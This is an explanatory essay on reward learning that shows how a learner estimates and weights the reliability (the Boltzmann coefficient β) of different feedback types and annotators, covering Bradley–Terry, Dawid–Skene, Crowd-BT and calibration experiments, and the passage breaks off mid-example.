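# Estimating how reliable each source is when learning a reward from several kinds of feedback and several people

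## How a human choice becomes evidence about a reward

Reward learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system works out from human feedback what people want it to do. The system learns a reward function, which gives every possible behaviour a number, higher for behaviour people like better. Engineers can then train a robot or a language model to maximise that reward. They could instead write the reward function by hand, but this usually goes badly. Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026) give the standard reason in *MAVRL*, which is that subtle preferences, safety considerations and trade-offs are hard to encode, and small errors in the function can lead to unsafe behaviour. Most people also find it easier to judge behaviour than to specify it.

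Those judgements come in several forms, or feedback types. Someone can show a robot how to do the task (a demonstration), pick the better of two attempts (a comparison), give a rating, or hit the stop button. The judgements may come from many people, and sometimes from an AI judge. Here, a "source" can be a feedback type, a person or an AI judge. Sources err at different rates. Steering a robot arm with a clumsy joystick records a person's wishes much less accurately than choosing between two videos does, and some annotators click through for the pay instead of reading carefully. A learner that combines sources has to decide how much weight to give each one, and most work on that question uses a single number, the rationality coefficient β.

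### The Boltzmann choice rule

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, proposed treating every kind of feedback as a choice from a set of options, the choice set. For a comparison, the choice set is the two clips on the screen. For a demonstration, it is every path the person could have taken, though nobody lists them. For a stop button, the options are pressing and not pressing. Pressing stands for what the robot did so far followed by standing still, and not pressing stands for what the robot was about to do. A press therefore amounts to a comparison between those two behaviours.

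The person does not always choose the best option. If r(c) is the reward of the behaviour that option c stands for, the Boltzmann choice rule gives the probability of choosing c from the set C as

P(c | r, C) = exp(β · r(c)) / Σ exp(β · r(c′)), with the sum running over every option c′ in C.

At β = 0 the person is equally likely to choose any option, whatever its reward, and as β goes to infinity, the probability of choosing the best option approaches 1.

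Jeon and colleagues derive this formula by assuming that a person's choices are, on average, within some margin of the best, and assuming as little as possible beyond that (technically, by taking the distribution with maximum entropy). A wider margin gives a lower β. An older derivation assumes that a person senses each option's worth with a random error, drawn from a skewed bell curve called the Gumbel distribution, and picks whichever option looks best. The difference between two such errors follows a logistic distribution, and *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) derives the two-option version of the formula from this. In this derivation, β is the inverse of the spread of the errors.

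With two options the rule shrinks to the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A over B) = σ(β(r_A − r_B)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x).

*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the standard form in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains language models on people's comparisons of the models' answers. The table gives the chance of picking the better option.

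| β | Reward gap 0.5 | Reward gap 1 | Reward gap 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 51.2% | 52.5% | 57.4% |
| 1 | 62.2% | 73.1% | 95.3% |
| 2 | 73.1% | 88.1% | 99.8% |

Along each row, mistakes get rarer as the gap between the options widens. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) acknowledges that the rule misses some nuances of human decisions, but defends it on the grounds that people err more when the options are close.

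The rule also describes misled people poorly, although it works well for careless ones. For any β above zero, it predicts that people will choose the better of two options more than half the time. Horter and colleagues bring up the Linda problem, in which most people think a politically active philosophy graduate is more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller. This is impossible, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, and no positive β can reproduce a majority for the wrong answer.

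β is not an accuracy rate either, because accuracy also depends on the choice set. Someone with a β of 2 picks the better of two options 88% of the time when their rewards differ by 1. If the best option is instead among 99 others, each worse by 1, the same person picks it only 7% of the time. The estimated β therefore depends on which options the modeller includes in the set. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, model a stop as a choice among all the moments at which the person could have pressed the button, whereas Jeon and colleagues use two options. The same press can then require a different β in each model. Ghosal and colleagues also apply the rule to demonstrations one action at a time, so β multiplies the long-run value of a single action, whereas in a comparison it multiplies the total reward of a whole clip.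 Equal coefficients for the two feedback types therefore need not mean that the person was equally careful in both.

### From one answer to a changed belief

The rule gives the probability of each choice under a given reward, so the learner uses Bayes' rule to infer the reward from the choice. The new probability of a candidate reward is proportional to its old probability times the probability of the person's choice under that reward.

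A household robot can cross a room over the rug, which is the shorter way, or around it. The learner considers two candidate rewards and initially gives each a probability of 1/2. Under "protect the rug", going around is worth 1 more than going over. Under "save time", going over is worth 1 more than going around. The owner picks the path around the rug.

The learner does not know the owner's true β, so it has to use an assumed coefficient, β̂, which affects how far the owner's click moves its belief. With β̂ = 1, this choice had a probability of 73% under "protect the rug" and 27% under "save time", so the learner now believes "protect the rug" with probability 73%. After the same click, that probability would be 88% with β̂ = 2 and only 52.5% with β̂ = 0.1.

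Log-odds make the pattern plain. The log-odds between two candidates is the logarithm of how much more probable one is than the other: zero at even odds, positive when the first is ahead. The answer above shifts it by

log [σ(β̂) / σ(−β̂)] = log [(1 + e^β̂) / (1 + e^−β̂)] = log e^β̂ = β̂.

Suppose one candidate reward puts the gap between two options at +1 and another puts it at −1. A source's answer about which option is better then shifts the log-odds between the two rewards by exactly β̂, the coefficient assumed for that source, so β̂ is the source's weight.

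### Pooling several sources

When several people answer, or one person answers in several ways, the joint probability of the answers is the product of their separate probabilities if they are independent given the reward. Jeon and colleagues write the pooled likelihood this way, with a separate β for each signal. Baur and colleagues also multiply the likelihoods of demonstrations, comparisons, ratings and stops. The learner's resulting probabilities over candidate rewards are called the pooled posterior.

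Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. Statisticians call the logarithm of a likelihood ratio the "weight of evidence". *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) restates I. J. Good's result that this is the only measure that both adds up across independent observations and respects the likelihood principle (the rule that data bear on hypotheses only through their likelihoods). In the rug example, pooling is therefore a vote weighted by β̂. Suppose three members of the household, each with β̂ = 0.5, want the robot to go around, and a fourth with β̂ = 2 wants it to go over. The log-odds for "protect the rug" are 1.5 − 2 = −0.5, a probability of 38%, so the fourth person outvotes the other three. That result is right only if the estimate of 2 is not too high. By the same arithmetic, twenty agreeing answers at β̂ = 0.1 are needed to match a single answer at β̂ = 2.

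An earlier result in voting theory gives the same weights. Nitzan and Paroush proved in 1982 that when voters err independently and their accuracies p are known, the best way to combine their votes is a majority vote in which each voter has weight log(p / (1 − p)). *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (2013) analyses this rule. At a reward gap of 1, a Boltzmann chooser has accuracy σ(β), so its weight is log(σ(β) / (1 − σ(β))) = β.

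Summing the evidence assumes that people's mistakes are independent, meaning that one person's mistake doesn't help predict another's. Their answers should still agree, since they are all responding to the same reward. But if ten annotators all fall for the same confident-sounding wrong answer, the sum counts one mistake ten times, and no setting of the individual coefficients can account for the mistake being shared.

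The equality between β̂ and weight also requires the two gaps to be equal and opposite. Suppose one candidate puts the options 1 apart and the other has them tied. An answer that agrees with the first candidate can raise its log-odds by at most log 2, about 0.69, however large β̂ is. An answer against it can lower them without limit as β̂ grows, and at β̂ = 5 it lowers them by 4.3. If the first candidate is correct and the learner trusts a source too much, one mistaken answer can therefore lower that candidate's log-odds far more than one correct answer raises them.

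Training a large reward model adjusts a neural network step by step to make the observed answers more probable, instead of keeping a list of candidates. Horter and colleagues lower β̂ for comparisons they suspect, to downweight them. This mostly works, but it is not quite the same as multiplying a comparison's share of the training loss by a smaller number. The pull of one comparison on the learned reward gap is β̂ · σ(−β̂ · gap). At a gap of zero this is β̂ / 2, which is proportional to the coefficient. But if the learned gap is already 3 in favour of the chosen answer, a comparison with β̂ = 2 pulls with a force of 0.005 and one with β̂ = 0.5 pulls with a force of 0.09, because a low coefficient needs a wider gap before it makes the observed answer probable.

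### Only the product is visible

Noise in a person's choices can show how much more they value one option than another. If someone prefers B to A 73% of the time and C to B 88% of the time, the log-odds of those choices are 1 and 2, so under the Boltzmann model the step from B to C is worth twice the step from A to B. A person who never erred would choose B over A and C over B every time, which would show only the order. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) prove in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that, with unlimited data and a known β, Boltzmann-noisy comparisons carry strictly more information about the reward than noiseless ones. They add that this result relies very heavily on the noise having exactly the Boltzmann form.

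Part of the benefit is lost when β is unknown. The choice probabilities depend on β and the rewards only through the product β(r_A − r_B), so doubling every reward and halving every β leaves every probability unchanged. We therefore can't distinguish the two descriptions, however many choices we observe. Adding a constant to every reward also changes nothing. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which estimates rewards and crowdworkers' coefficients from the same comparisons, fixes the scale and the constant by convention. After each round of estimation, it centres the rewards on zero, rescales them to a standard size, and adjusts the workers' coefficients to compensate. The paper describes a worker with β = 1 as a perfect annotator, meaning one who follows the Bradley–Terry model in these units. Such a worker still picks the worse item 27% of the time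 when the rewards differ by 1.

Economists who model choices face the same ambiguity. Hess (2026), in *Nested logit*, examines models that sort options into nested groups, each with its own scale, and finds that the analyst must fix exactly one scale, however many levels there are. The data can then determine the ratios among the rest. Fixing that one scale only sets the units and does not affect behaviour.

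This is nearly harmless for a learner with one source. Skalse and Abate (2022) show in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that with unlimited demonstrations, a wrong β doesn't change how the learner ranks all possible policies (rules for how to act). No other error in the Boltzmann model has this property. But real data sets are finite, and the learner usually starts with a prior belief about how large rewards can be. The rug example fixed the gaps at 1, which gave β̂ a definite meaning. Ghosal and colleagues show that under such a prior, a higher β̂ makes the learner more confident after the same answers.

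When several sources share one reward, they also share its units, so a learner has to get the ratios between their β coefficients right. Suppose the true β is 2 for comparisons and 0.5 for demonstrations. A learner that assumes 4 and 1 has the right ratio. It recovers every reward gap at half its true size, which leaves the ranking of behaviors unchanged. A learner that assumes 1 and 1 has the wrong ratio. If the comparisons are about speed and the demonstrations about the rug, and the owner cares equally about both, with a true gap of 1 each, this learner will estimate the speed gap as 2 and the rug gap as 0.5. It will conclude that speed matters four times as much, and more data of the same kind will only make it more confident. The scale ambiguity is not the only obstacle to separating reliability from reward.

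### Regret

Errors in a learned reward matter because of how they affect the system's behaviour. This effect is usually measured by regret, which is the true reward of the best available behaviour minus the true reward of the behaviour that looks best under the learned reward. Ghosal and colleagues compute regret by averaging the candidate rewards, weighted by posterior probability, letting the robot optimise that average, and scoring the resulting behaviour under the true reward. Regret is zero when the learned reward is uniformly half the right size, and it is also zero when the learned reward overvalues speed fourfold, until the robot meets a case where speed and the rug conflict.

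Regret can therefore stay the same even when β̂ varies a good deal. After the owner's single answer, the robot goes around the rug whether β̂ is 0.1 or 2, because "protect the rug" is more likely in either case. In the divided household, the route depends on β̂. Lowering the fourth person's β̂ from 2 to 1 changes the log-odds from −0.5 to +0.5, so the robot goes around the rug instead of over it.

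## Before 2022: one constant in reward learning, a skill score per worker in crowdsourcing

A learner can only weight its sources well if it has a sensible β̂ for each of them. Until 2022, hardly anyone in reward learning tried to work one out. Researchers picked one value for everybody or left the coefficient out of the formula. Statisticians had known how to estimate a separate error rate for each person since 1979, and by 2020 crowdsourcing researchers, who had almost no contact with reward learning, were estimating a separate β for each worker.

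### One constant for everybody

The coefficient entered reward learning through work on demonstrations. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) models an expert who takes an action in each of a series of situations. The probability of an action grows exponentially with α times its long-run value, where α expresses how confident we are that the expert can pick good actions. This α is the same coefficient as β. Ramachandran and Amir say in a footnote that the probabilities should be conditioned on α too, but they treat it as just a parameter for simplicity. They list the use of several experts among the method's advantages, but they model only one and do not report the value of α in their experiments.

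Those experiments do show that a rough model of the expert can be good enough. Ramachandran and Amir simulated two kinds of flawed expert, one that had stopped learning a little short of the best policy and one that looked only a fixed number of steps ahead. Neither errs in the way the Boltzmann rule describes, but on problems with 10 to 1,000 states, the method still recovered rewards closer to the truth than an earlier algorithm did. Each run had a single expert, though, so the learner never had to weigh one expert against another.

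Fixing α also affects the proof that the algorithm runs quickly, which requires tiny rewards, on the order of 1/N for a problem with N states. Only the product of α and the rewards affects the probabilities, so shrinking the rewards while α stays fixed makes the modelled expert's choices more random. Ramachandran and Amir say the requirement is no real restriction, because scaling the rewards back up afterwards doesn't change the best policy, but this overlooks the effect on the probabilities. With 1,000 states, rewards within 1/1,000 of zero, α = 1, and a discount factor of 0.9 (each step into the future counts for 90% as much as the one before), two actions can differ in long-run value by at most 0.02. The learner covered by the speed guarantee then assumes that the expert prefers the better action at most 50.5% of the time, which is almost random.

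*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) dropped the coefficient β. In its model, the probability of a whole route is proportional to exp(reward). The reward is a weighted sum of road features, such as miles of interstate and number of left turns, and the weights can be any size, so they absorb any value of β. To report the results, Ziebart and colleagues converted the learned costs to seconds by assuming a speed of 65 miles an hour on interstates.

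Their data came from 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers, whose trips they recorded over 12 weeks and more than 100,000 miles. They pooled the trips and learned a "collective utility function" for the drivers. The predicted route shared 78.8% of its distance with the route the driver took, against 72.4% for a model that picked the fastest route. But pooling gave every trip the same weight, however well its driver knew the roads.

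Ziebart and colleagues also objected to applying the Boltzmann rule one action at a time, which Ramachandran and Amir had done. Suppose three equally good routes lead from A to B, and two of them start with the same turn. A model of whole routes gives each a probability of one third. A model of single actions splits the probability evenly at the first junction, so the route that branches off alone gets 50% and the other two get 25% each. The same β describes different behaviour depending on whether the rule is applied to whole routes or single actions.

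*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) brought comparisons to large neural networks. Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second clips from Atari games and simulated robots, and a network learned a reward that predicted which clip they would prefer. The basic formula is the Bradley–Terry model with no coefficient. The scale is again a convention, since the learned rewards are normalised to a mean of zero and a constant spread.

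The algorithm that Christiano and colleagues actually ran has one addition. It assumes a 10% chance that the person answers uniformly at random, on the grounds that people have a constant chance of slipping up however different the two clips are. The model becomes

P(A over B) = 0.9 · σ(r_A − r_B) + 0.05.

Half of the random answers are right by luck, so the predicted error rate never falls below 5%. This also limits the influence of any one answer, which can multiply the odds of one candidate reward over another by at most 0.95 / 0.05 = 19, a shift of 2.9 in the log-odds. The plain Bradley–Terry model has no such limit. Christiano and colleagues say that allowing for random answers helped in early experiments, but they don't remove this allowance in any of the six variations they report, so its contribution is unknown.

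The 10% applies equally to every contractor, although Christiano and colleagues suspect that contractors differed. On most of the Atari games, human answers worked about as well as the same number of error-free simulated answers or slightly worse, and often about as well as 40% fewer simulated ones. They list inconsistency between contractors as a possible cause, along with human error and the uneven rate at which contractors worked. They suggest improving the outsourcing process, but don't suggest estimating which contractors were inconsistent.

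Using one constant β was reasonable. With a single source, a wrong β mostly changes the scale of the learned reward. A constant also doesn't have to be estimated, which matters when each person has answered only a few questions. Fixing β also makes the best reward easier to find. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, the log-likelihood of a set of comparisons is then concave, so a hill-climbing algorithm can't get stuck on a false peak. Ziebart and colleagues get the same benefit for routes when actions have predictable results. If each person has an unknown β, the model multiplies it by the unknown reward weights, and Shejole and colleagues point out that the log-likelihood is then no longer concave.

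These arguments either appeal to convenience or apply to a single source, so they don't justify using one constant for 25 taxi drivers. The practice of using one constant has continued. *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (2024) simulates people's answers with one β, tuned so that about 95% of the answers agree with the reward. A target accuracy is easier to choose than a value of β, but the β that achieves it depends on how much the two options in each test pair differ in reward.

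### Dawid and Skene's error tables

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, started from patient records, where observers make mistakes and often nobody knows the true answer. They give each observer a table of error rates, which lists how often that observer gives each possible response for each possible true answer. Since neither the tables nor the true answers are known, they estimate both with the expectation–maximisation (EM) algorithm. It alternates between using Bayes' rule to work out the probable true answers from the current tables and updating the tables by counting responses against those probable answers. Dawid and Skene describe the algorithm as "slow but sure".

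Crowdsourcing companies still use the method, and Toloka's *crowdkit.aggregation.classification.dawid skene.DawidSkene* documents one implementation. In outline:

1. Guess the true answers, for instance by majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as true and compute each worker's error table, along with how common each true answer is (the M-step).
3. Treat the tables as true and compute the probability of each possible answer for each item (the E-step).
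4. Go back to step 2, counting each item fractionally according to those probabilities, and stop when the numbers settle.

Suppose workers A, B and C each watch the same 20 clips of a household robot and say whether it touched the rug. The table groups the clips by the workers' answers. The last column already shows the result of the first round.

| A | B | C | Clips | Majority | Probability of "yes" after one round |
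|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | 5 | yes | 98% |
| yes | no | yes | 3 | yes | 86% |
| yes | yes | no | 1 | yes | 86% |
| no | yes | yes | 1 | yes | 41% |
| yes | no | no | 1 | no | 40% |
| no | no | yes | 5 | no | 7% |
| no | yes | no | 2 | no | 7% |
| no | no | no | 2 | no | 1% |

By majority vote, the robot touched the rug in ten clips and missed it in the other ten. Counting how often each worker agrees with the majority gives the first error tables:

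| Worker | Says "yes" when the majority does | Says "no" when the majority does |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 90% |
| B | 70% | 80% |
| C | 90% | 50% |

For the clip where A said "no" and B and C said "yes", the probability of these three answers is 0.1 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.063 if the robot touched the rug and 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.09 if it didn't. The two possibilities were equally likely beforehand, so the probability that the robot touched the rug is 0.063 / (0.063 + 0.09), or 41%, which means A's "no" is more likely to be correct even though B and C both disagreed.

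C's row shows why Dawid and Skene use a table instead of a single score. C says "yes" to half of the clips where the robot missed the rug, so a "yes" from C is weak evidence and raises the odds that the robot touched the rug by a factor of only 1.8. A "no" from C is stronger evidence and raises the odds that the robot missed the rug by a factor of 5. C's overall accuracy of 70% doesn't show this difference.

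In the next round, A's figures barely change, to 90% and 88%. B's fall to 65% and 74%, and C's to 85% and 44%. The chance of "yes" drops to 28% for the clip where A alone said "no" and rises to 52% for the clip where A alone said "yes", so the method's answer now matches A's on both.

That may be wrong, because A agrees with the others most often and the method treats agreement as accuracy. The method assumes that workers err independently given the true answer, so if A and B shared a misconception, it would overestimate the accuracy of both. It also assumes that clips with the same true answer are equally hard. The data would be equally probable if every true answer were reversed and every worker's table changed to match. Starting from the majority vote steers the algorithm towards the version in which people are usually right.

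### From labels to comparisons

Dawid and Skene's method can handle comparisons if we treat "which is better?" as a label with two values, but it would then estimate the label for each pair separately. A hundred items make 4,950 pairs, and most of them would get no answers. A reward model instead gives each item one reward, so an answer about A and B also helps estimate how A compares with C.

Chen and colleagues combined worker scores with rewards in 2013, in a method called Crowd-BT. Shejole and colleagues give its formula. If worker s has a score η_s between 0 and 1, then

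P(A over B) = η_s · σ(r_A − r_B) + (1 − η_s) · σ(r_B − r_A).

With probability η_s the worker answers according to the true rewards, and otherwise according to the same rewards with the signs flipped. A worker with η = 1 follows the Bradley–Terry model, one with η = 1/2 is a spammer (someone whose answers don't depend on what they are judging), and one with η near 0 reliably gets comparisons backwards. Like Dawid and Skene's method, Crowd-BT alternates between updating the rewards with the scores held fixed and updating the scores with the rewards held fixed. It needs some questions with known answers to set the starting scores, and Chen and colleagues did not prove that it converges.

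In 2020 Jin and colleagues published the heterogeneous Bradley–Terry model, which gives each worker a β instead:

P(A over B) = σ(β_s · (r_A − r_B)).

Jin and colleagues fit it by taking small steps on the rewards and the coefficients in turn, and prove that this converges. They also offer a version with normally distributed errors.

The two models predict nearly the same accuracy on hard questions but differ on easy ones. The table compares a Crowd-BT worker with η = 0.8 and a heterogeneous Bradley–Terry worker with β = 0.57. These values make both workers equally accurate at a reward gap of 1.

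| Reward gap | Crowd-BT, η = 0.8 | Heterogeneous Bradley–Terry, β = 0.57 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 57% | 57% |
| 1 | 64% | 64% |
| 3 | 77% | 85% |
| 6 | 80% | 97% |

The Crowd-BT worker gets one in five questions wrong even when the answer is obvious, whereas the β worker's error rate falls toward zero as the answer becomes more obvious. Crowd-BT therefore suits people who click carelessly or misread the instructions, and a β suits people who try but can't always tell close options apart.

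Real annotators do both, and a model with only a β handles careless slips badly. Suppose someone answers 20 easy questions, each with a reward gap of 6, and misclicks once. The β that best fits a 95% success rate at that gap is log(19) / 6, or 0.49. With that β, the model predicts that this person would pick the better of two options only 62% of the time at a gap of 1, not far above the 50% expected from guessing, even if they are careful and their only error was a misclick.

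Christiano and colleagues had added their 10% allowance for this kind of slip. Their formula is equivalent to Crowd-BT with every contractor's score fixed at 0.95. The Crowd-BT probability can be rearranged as (2η − 1) · σ(r_A − r_B) + (1 − η), which at η = 0.95 is 0.9 · σ(r_A − r_B) + 0.05. Their paper cites neither Crowd-BT nor Dawid and Skene.

Crowdsourcing researchers also modelled what causes workers' errors. In Factor-BT (Bugakova et al., 2019), a worker either answers from the true rewards or responds to irrelevant features of the task, such as which item is on the left of the screen. The model estimates how prone each worker is to this and which features sway them. This helps when many workers habitually pick the left-hand item, because the model can attribute their agreement to the layout. The successors to these crowdsourcing methods, from 2025 and 2026, mostly build on the version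 with a β for each worker.

### Every feedback type as a choice

Crowdsourcing projects usually asked many workers one kind of question, whereas in robotics one person might demonstrate a task, push the robot, talk to it or hit the stop button. Researchers had built a separate method for nearly every kind of feedback before Jeon and colleagues unified these methods under the Boltzmann rule in 2020.

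Reward functions score behaviour, but much feedback, such as the sentence "Do not go over the water", isn't behaviour. To treat such feedback as a choice from a set, Jeon and colleagues use a grounding function, ψ, which maps each option to a robot behaviour or a probability distribution over behaviours. In the Boltzmann rule, r(c) then becomes E[r(ψ(c))], the average reward of the behaviours that option c stands for. To add a new feedback type, a researcher has to specify only the set of options C and the grounding function ψ.

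| Feedback type | Choice set | What an option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two behaviours on show | The behaviour itself |
| Demonstration | Every behaviour the person could have shown | The behaviour itself |
| Correction | Every push the person could have given the robot | The robot's path, bent smoothly to follow the push |
| Improvement | The robot's path and the person's improved version | The path itself |
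| Stop command | Pressing or not pressing | Standing still from now on, or carrying on |
| Language | Every instruction the person might have given | A random behaviour that fits the instruction |
| Hand-written reward | Every reward function the designer might have written | What the robot does under it in the training environments |
| Praise or punishment | Praise or punishment | What the robot did, or what the person expected |
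| State of the room | Every state the room could be in | A random human history that ends in that state |
| Credit assignment | Every stretch of a given length in the robot's path | The stretch itself |

Several rows correct a naive reading of the feedback. A robot could literally obey "Do not go into the water" by never moving, but the choice set includes other instructions, and a person who wanted it to stay still would probably have said so. Studies show that people praise a robot for doing better than they expected, so a learner that treats each "+1" as a fixed quantity of reward will misread them. The state of the room is also evidence, even though nobody meant it as feedback. If a carpet offers a short cut but has no footprints on it, people have probably been avoiding it.

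For most of these types, the choice set is only the modeller's assumption. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that this is risky, since a wrong choice set can lead to a wrong reward.

### Where β comes from

Jeon and colleagues' derivation of the Boltzmann rule from a margin of error also pins down what β measures. It builds on Herbert Simon's idea that people settle for an option that is good enough. Let ε be the amount by which a person's choices fall short of the best option on average, so that

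Σ P(c) · r(ψ(c)) = max r(ψ(c)) − ε.

Of the distributions that satisfy this condition, Jeon and colleagues take the one with the greatest entropy, −Σ P(c) log P(c). The standard way to maximise a quantity under a constraint is to add the constraint with a multiplier, here called β, and set the derivative for each P(c) to zero. This gives

−log P(c) − 1 + β · r(ψ(c)) + λ = 0,

where λ is a second multiplier that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for P(c) gives a constant times exp(β · r(ψ(c))), which is the Boltzmann rule. So β is the multiplier on the shortfall constraint, and each ε has exactly one β. A person who does worse than random guessing has a negative β.

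The derivation gives a β for only one choice set at a time. Suppose someone's choices earn 0.27 less reward than the best option on average, whatever the question. With two options whose rewards differ by 1, they pick the worse one 27% of the time, so β = 1. If the rewards differ by 10, they pick the worse one only 2.7% of the time, so β = 0.36. If there are 100 options and the other 99 are each worse than the best by 1, the same shortfall requires β = 5.6. If people really settle for a fixed shortfall, then no single β describes a person across questions, let alone across feedback types. Using one β per person is an assumption the derivation doesn't include.

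### One likelihood, and the values in the experiments

Once every feedback type has the same form, all of them can enter the pooled likelihood. A robot can therefore update one set of beliefs from demonstrations in the workshop, then from corrections in someone's home, and then from that person switching it off. The June 2020 preprint by Jeon and colleagues used a single β for every feedback type, but the published version gives each signal i its own coefficient, β_i.

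Their main experiments instead treat feedback as error-free, which amounts to setting β to infinity for every type. Each piece of feedback then becomes a hard constraint, so the learner discards every candidate reward under which the person's choice wasn't the best available.

In one case study, a robot arm must balance moving efficiently against keeping its distance from a person and a table. The learner starts with 1,371 candidate rewards. A hand-written reward that works in two training environments rules out many of them, but those left still lead to different behaviour in two new environments. After one improved path and one comparison, every remaining candidate produces the right behaviour in all four. With infinite β, learning is quick, but a single mistaken answer would have permanently eliminated the true reward, because later evidence cannot raise a candidate's probability from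 zero.

Infinite β also affects a finding about which feedback to request. On simulated grids, Jeon and colleagues let the learner request either a demonstration or a comparison, and measured how much each narrowed down the reward. Demonstrations were best at first, when the learner knew little, and comparisons were best later, for fine-tuning. A demonstration rules out more because the person chooses one path over every other possible path, while in a comparison they choose it over only one. But with infinite β, the simulated people demonstrated perfectly. Someone steering with a clumsy joystick would give less information per demonstration, so the best time to switch to comparisons could be much earlier.

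The paper does use finite coefficients in a smaller experiment on what it calls meta-choice, the person's choice of which type of feedback to give. For example, switching the robot off when they could have corrected it reveals something about what the person wants. Jeon and colleagues model this as a Boltzmann choice among feedback types, with its own coefficient β₀, separate from the coefficients for carrying out each type. They simulated people with various true values of β₀ and gave the robot assumed values from 0 to 10. The worst results came when the person chose a feedback type at random and the robot treated the choice as informative. When the person's β₀ was 2.5 or higher, a wrong assumption changed the robot's beliefs very little. Jeon and colleagues conclude that if a person seems bad at choosing between feedback types, the robot should ignore which type they chose.

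That experiment tests only the coefficient for choosing a type. The paper doesn't show how to estimate the β_i of demonstrations, comparisons or stop commands. It also doesn't measure how much a wrong β_i hurts reward learning, which Ghosal and colleagues did two years later.

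## 2022: what a wrong coefficient costs, feedback type by feedback type

Jeon and colleagues gave every feedback type its own β but no method for estimating it. In 2022, Ghosal and colleagues proposed asking people for feedback about a reward the experimenter already knows and measuring how closely their choices follow it. They compared a learner that does this with one that assumes β̂ = 1 for everything, as much earlier work had. Assuming too high a β harmed learning badly, while too low a β did almost no harm, at least for a learner with a single source. When a learner pools several sources, too low a β̂ for one is a further problem because it raises the relative weight of the others.

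### Three likelihoods and a calibration step

Ghosal and colleagues study demonstrations, comparisons and stop commands. In a demonstration, the person chooses one action at a time, so the probability of the whole demonstration is a product with one factor per step:

P(demonstration | r, β) = Π [exp(β · Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β · Q(s, b))].

Here s is the situation, a is the action the person took, and b runs over all the actions they could have taken. Q is the long-run value of an action, allowing for the person's noisy choices later. Jeon and colleagues had treated a demonstration as a choice among whole paths, but nobody can choose the robot's path in advance if it sometimes slips.

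A comparison follows the Bradley–Terry model, applied to the total reward of each path. For a stop command,

P(stop at t | r, β) = exp(β · R(t)) / Σ exp(β · R(k)),

where R(t) is the reward the robot has collected by time t, and k runs over every moment at which the person could have stopped it. Suppose the robot's next four steps are worth +1, +1, −1 and −1. The totals at the five possible stopping times are 0, 1, 2, 1 and 0. A person with β = 1 stops the robot at the best moment about half the time and one step late 18% of the time.

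To calibrate β, the experimenter tells the person what the reward is (say, how much each colour of tile is worth) and asks for feedback that fits it. β is then the only unknown, and the learner picks the value, β̂, that makes the feedback most probable. For comparisons and stops, setting the derivative of the log-likelihood to zero shows that β̂ is the value at which a Boltzmann chooser would, on average, collect as much reward as the person did. This is the shortfall condition from Jeon and colleagues' derivation, applied to data.

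Suppose someone answers 20 comparisons, each with a reward gap of 1, and gets 15 right. The fitted β̂ is log(15/5), or about 1.1. If they get all 20 right, the likelihood keeps rising with β, so no finite value maximises it and the learner needs a cap or a prior on β.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) argues that calibration needs a known reward because β is otherwise not identifiable. A known reward has a fixed scale, which removes the ambiguity between that scale and β. Ghosal and colleagues suggest that a learner could instead average over the possible rewards. That can work in their experiments, where every candidate reward has the same overall size, but without that restriction the ambiguity would return.

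They chose calibration for simplicity and don't present it as a practical method. It assumes that an experimenter can give someone a reward function to follow. People can follow a table of tile colours, but it is much harder to give someone a complete set of values for, say, polite conversation, and then treat their mistakes as typical of how they would express their own values.

### The gridworld

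The simulations use a 10-by-10 grid of tiles in four colours, with a goal in the bottom-right corner and a little randomness in how the robot moves. A reward function gives each colour a value, and the four values form a vector of length 1. The learner considers 1,000 such vectors, few enough to compute the posterior exactly.

In each run, the learner first calibrates on four randomly chosen known rewards, with five queries for each. It then gets feedback on five randomly chosen queries about an unknown reward. Ghosal and colleagues compare three versions of the learner. Default assumes β̂ = 1, Fitted uses the calibrated value, and Oracle uses the simulated person's true β. They score each by normalised regret, which is 0 if the robot behaves as well as possible and 1 if it does no better than moving at random.

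When the simulated person was very noisy, Fitted had much lower regret than Default and nearly matched Oracle. This held for all three feedback types. When the person's true β was above 1, so that Default underestimated it, the three learners did about equally well.

Fitting worked partly because it recovered β accurately, with a mean error of 0.054 for demonstrations, 0.06 for comparisons and 0.048 for stops. The comparison error is surprisingly small. Each answer adds gap² · p · (1 − p) to the precision of the estimate, where p is the chance of a correct answer. If the true β is 1, the most informative gap is about 2.4, and even twenty answers at that gap leave a standard error of 0.34. Ghosal and colleagues don't give the range of β behind their averages or say whether overestimates could cancel underestimates, so 0.06 is probably too small an error to expect from one person's twenty comparisons.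 Each demonstration contains many more choices than a comparison, so twenty demonstrations can determine β more precisely.

The results also depend on the measure used. Besides regret, Ghosal and colleagues measured the squared distance between the learned colour values and the true ones. On this measure, Default did worse than the others even when it underestimated β. They explain that rewards can differ by a constant and still lead to the same behaviour. Averaging probably contributes too, because a learner with a low β̂ gives weight to many candidates, and averaging vectors that point in different directions produces a short one. If the average points the right way but has half the right length, the best path generally stays the same, but the squared error is 0.25, compared with 1 for a learner that has no information and an average of zero.

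### Why trusting too much costs more

A version of the rug example shows how the asymmetry arises. Suppose the owner wants to protect the rug, and going around it is worth 3 more than going over it. The learner starts with even odds between this hypothesis and one other, that the owner doesn't care. It asks the owner five times to choose between two equally long paths, one around the rug and one over it. The owner picks the path around it four times and the path over it once, by mistake. With a reward gap of 3, choosing correctly 80% of the time corresponds to a β of 0.46.

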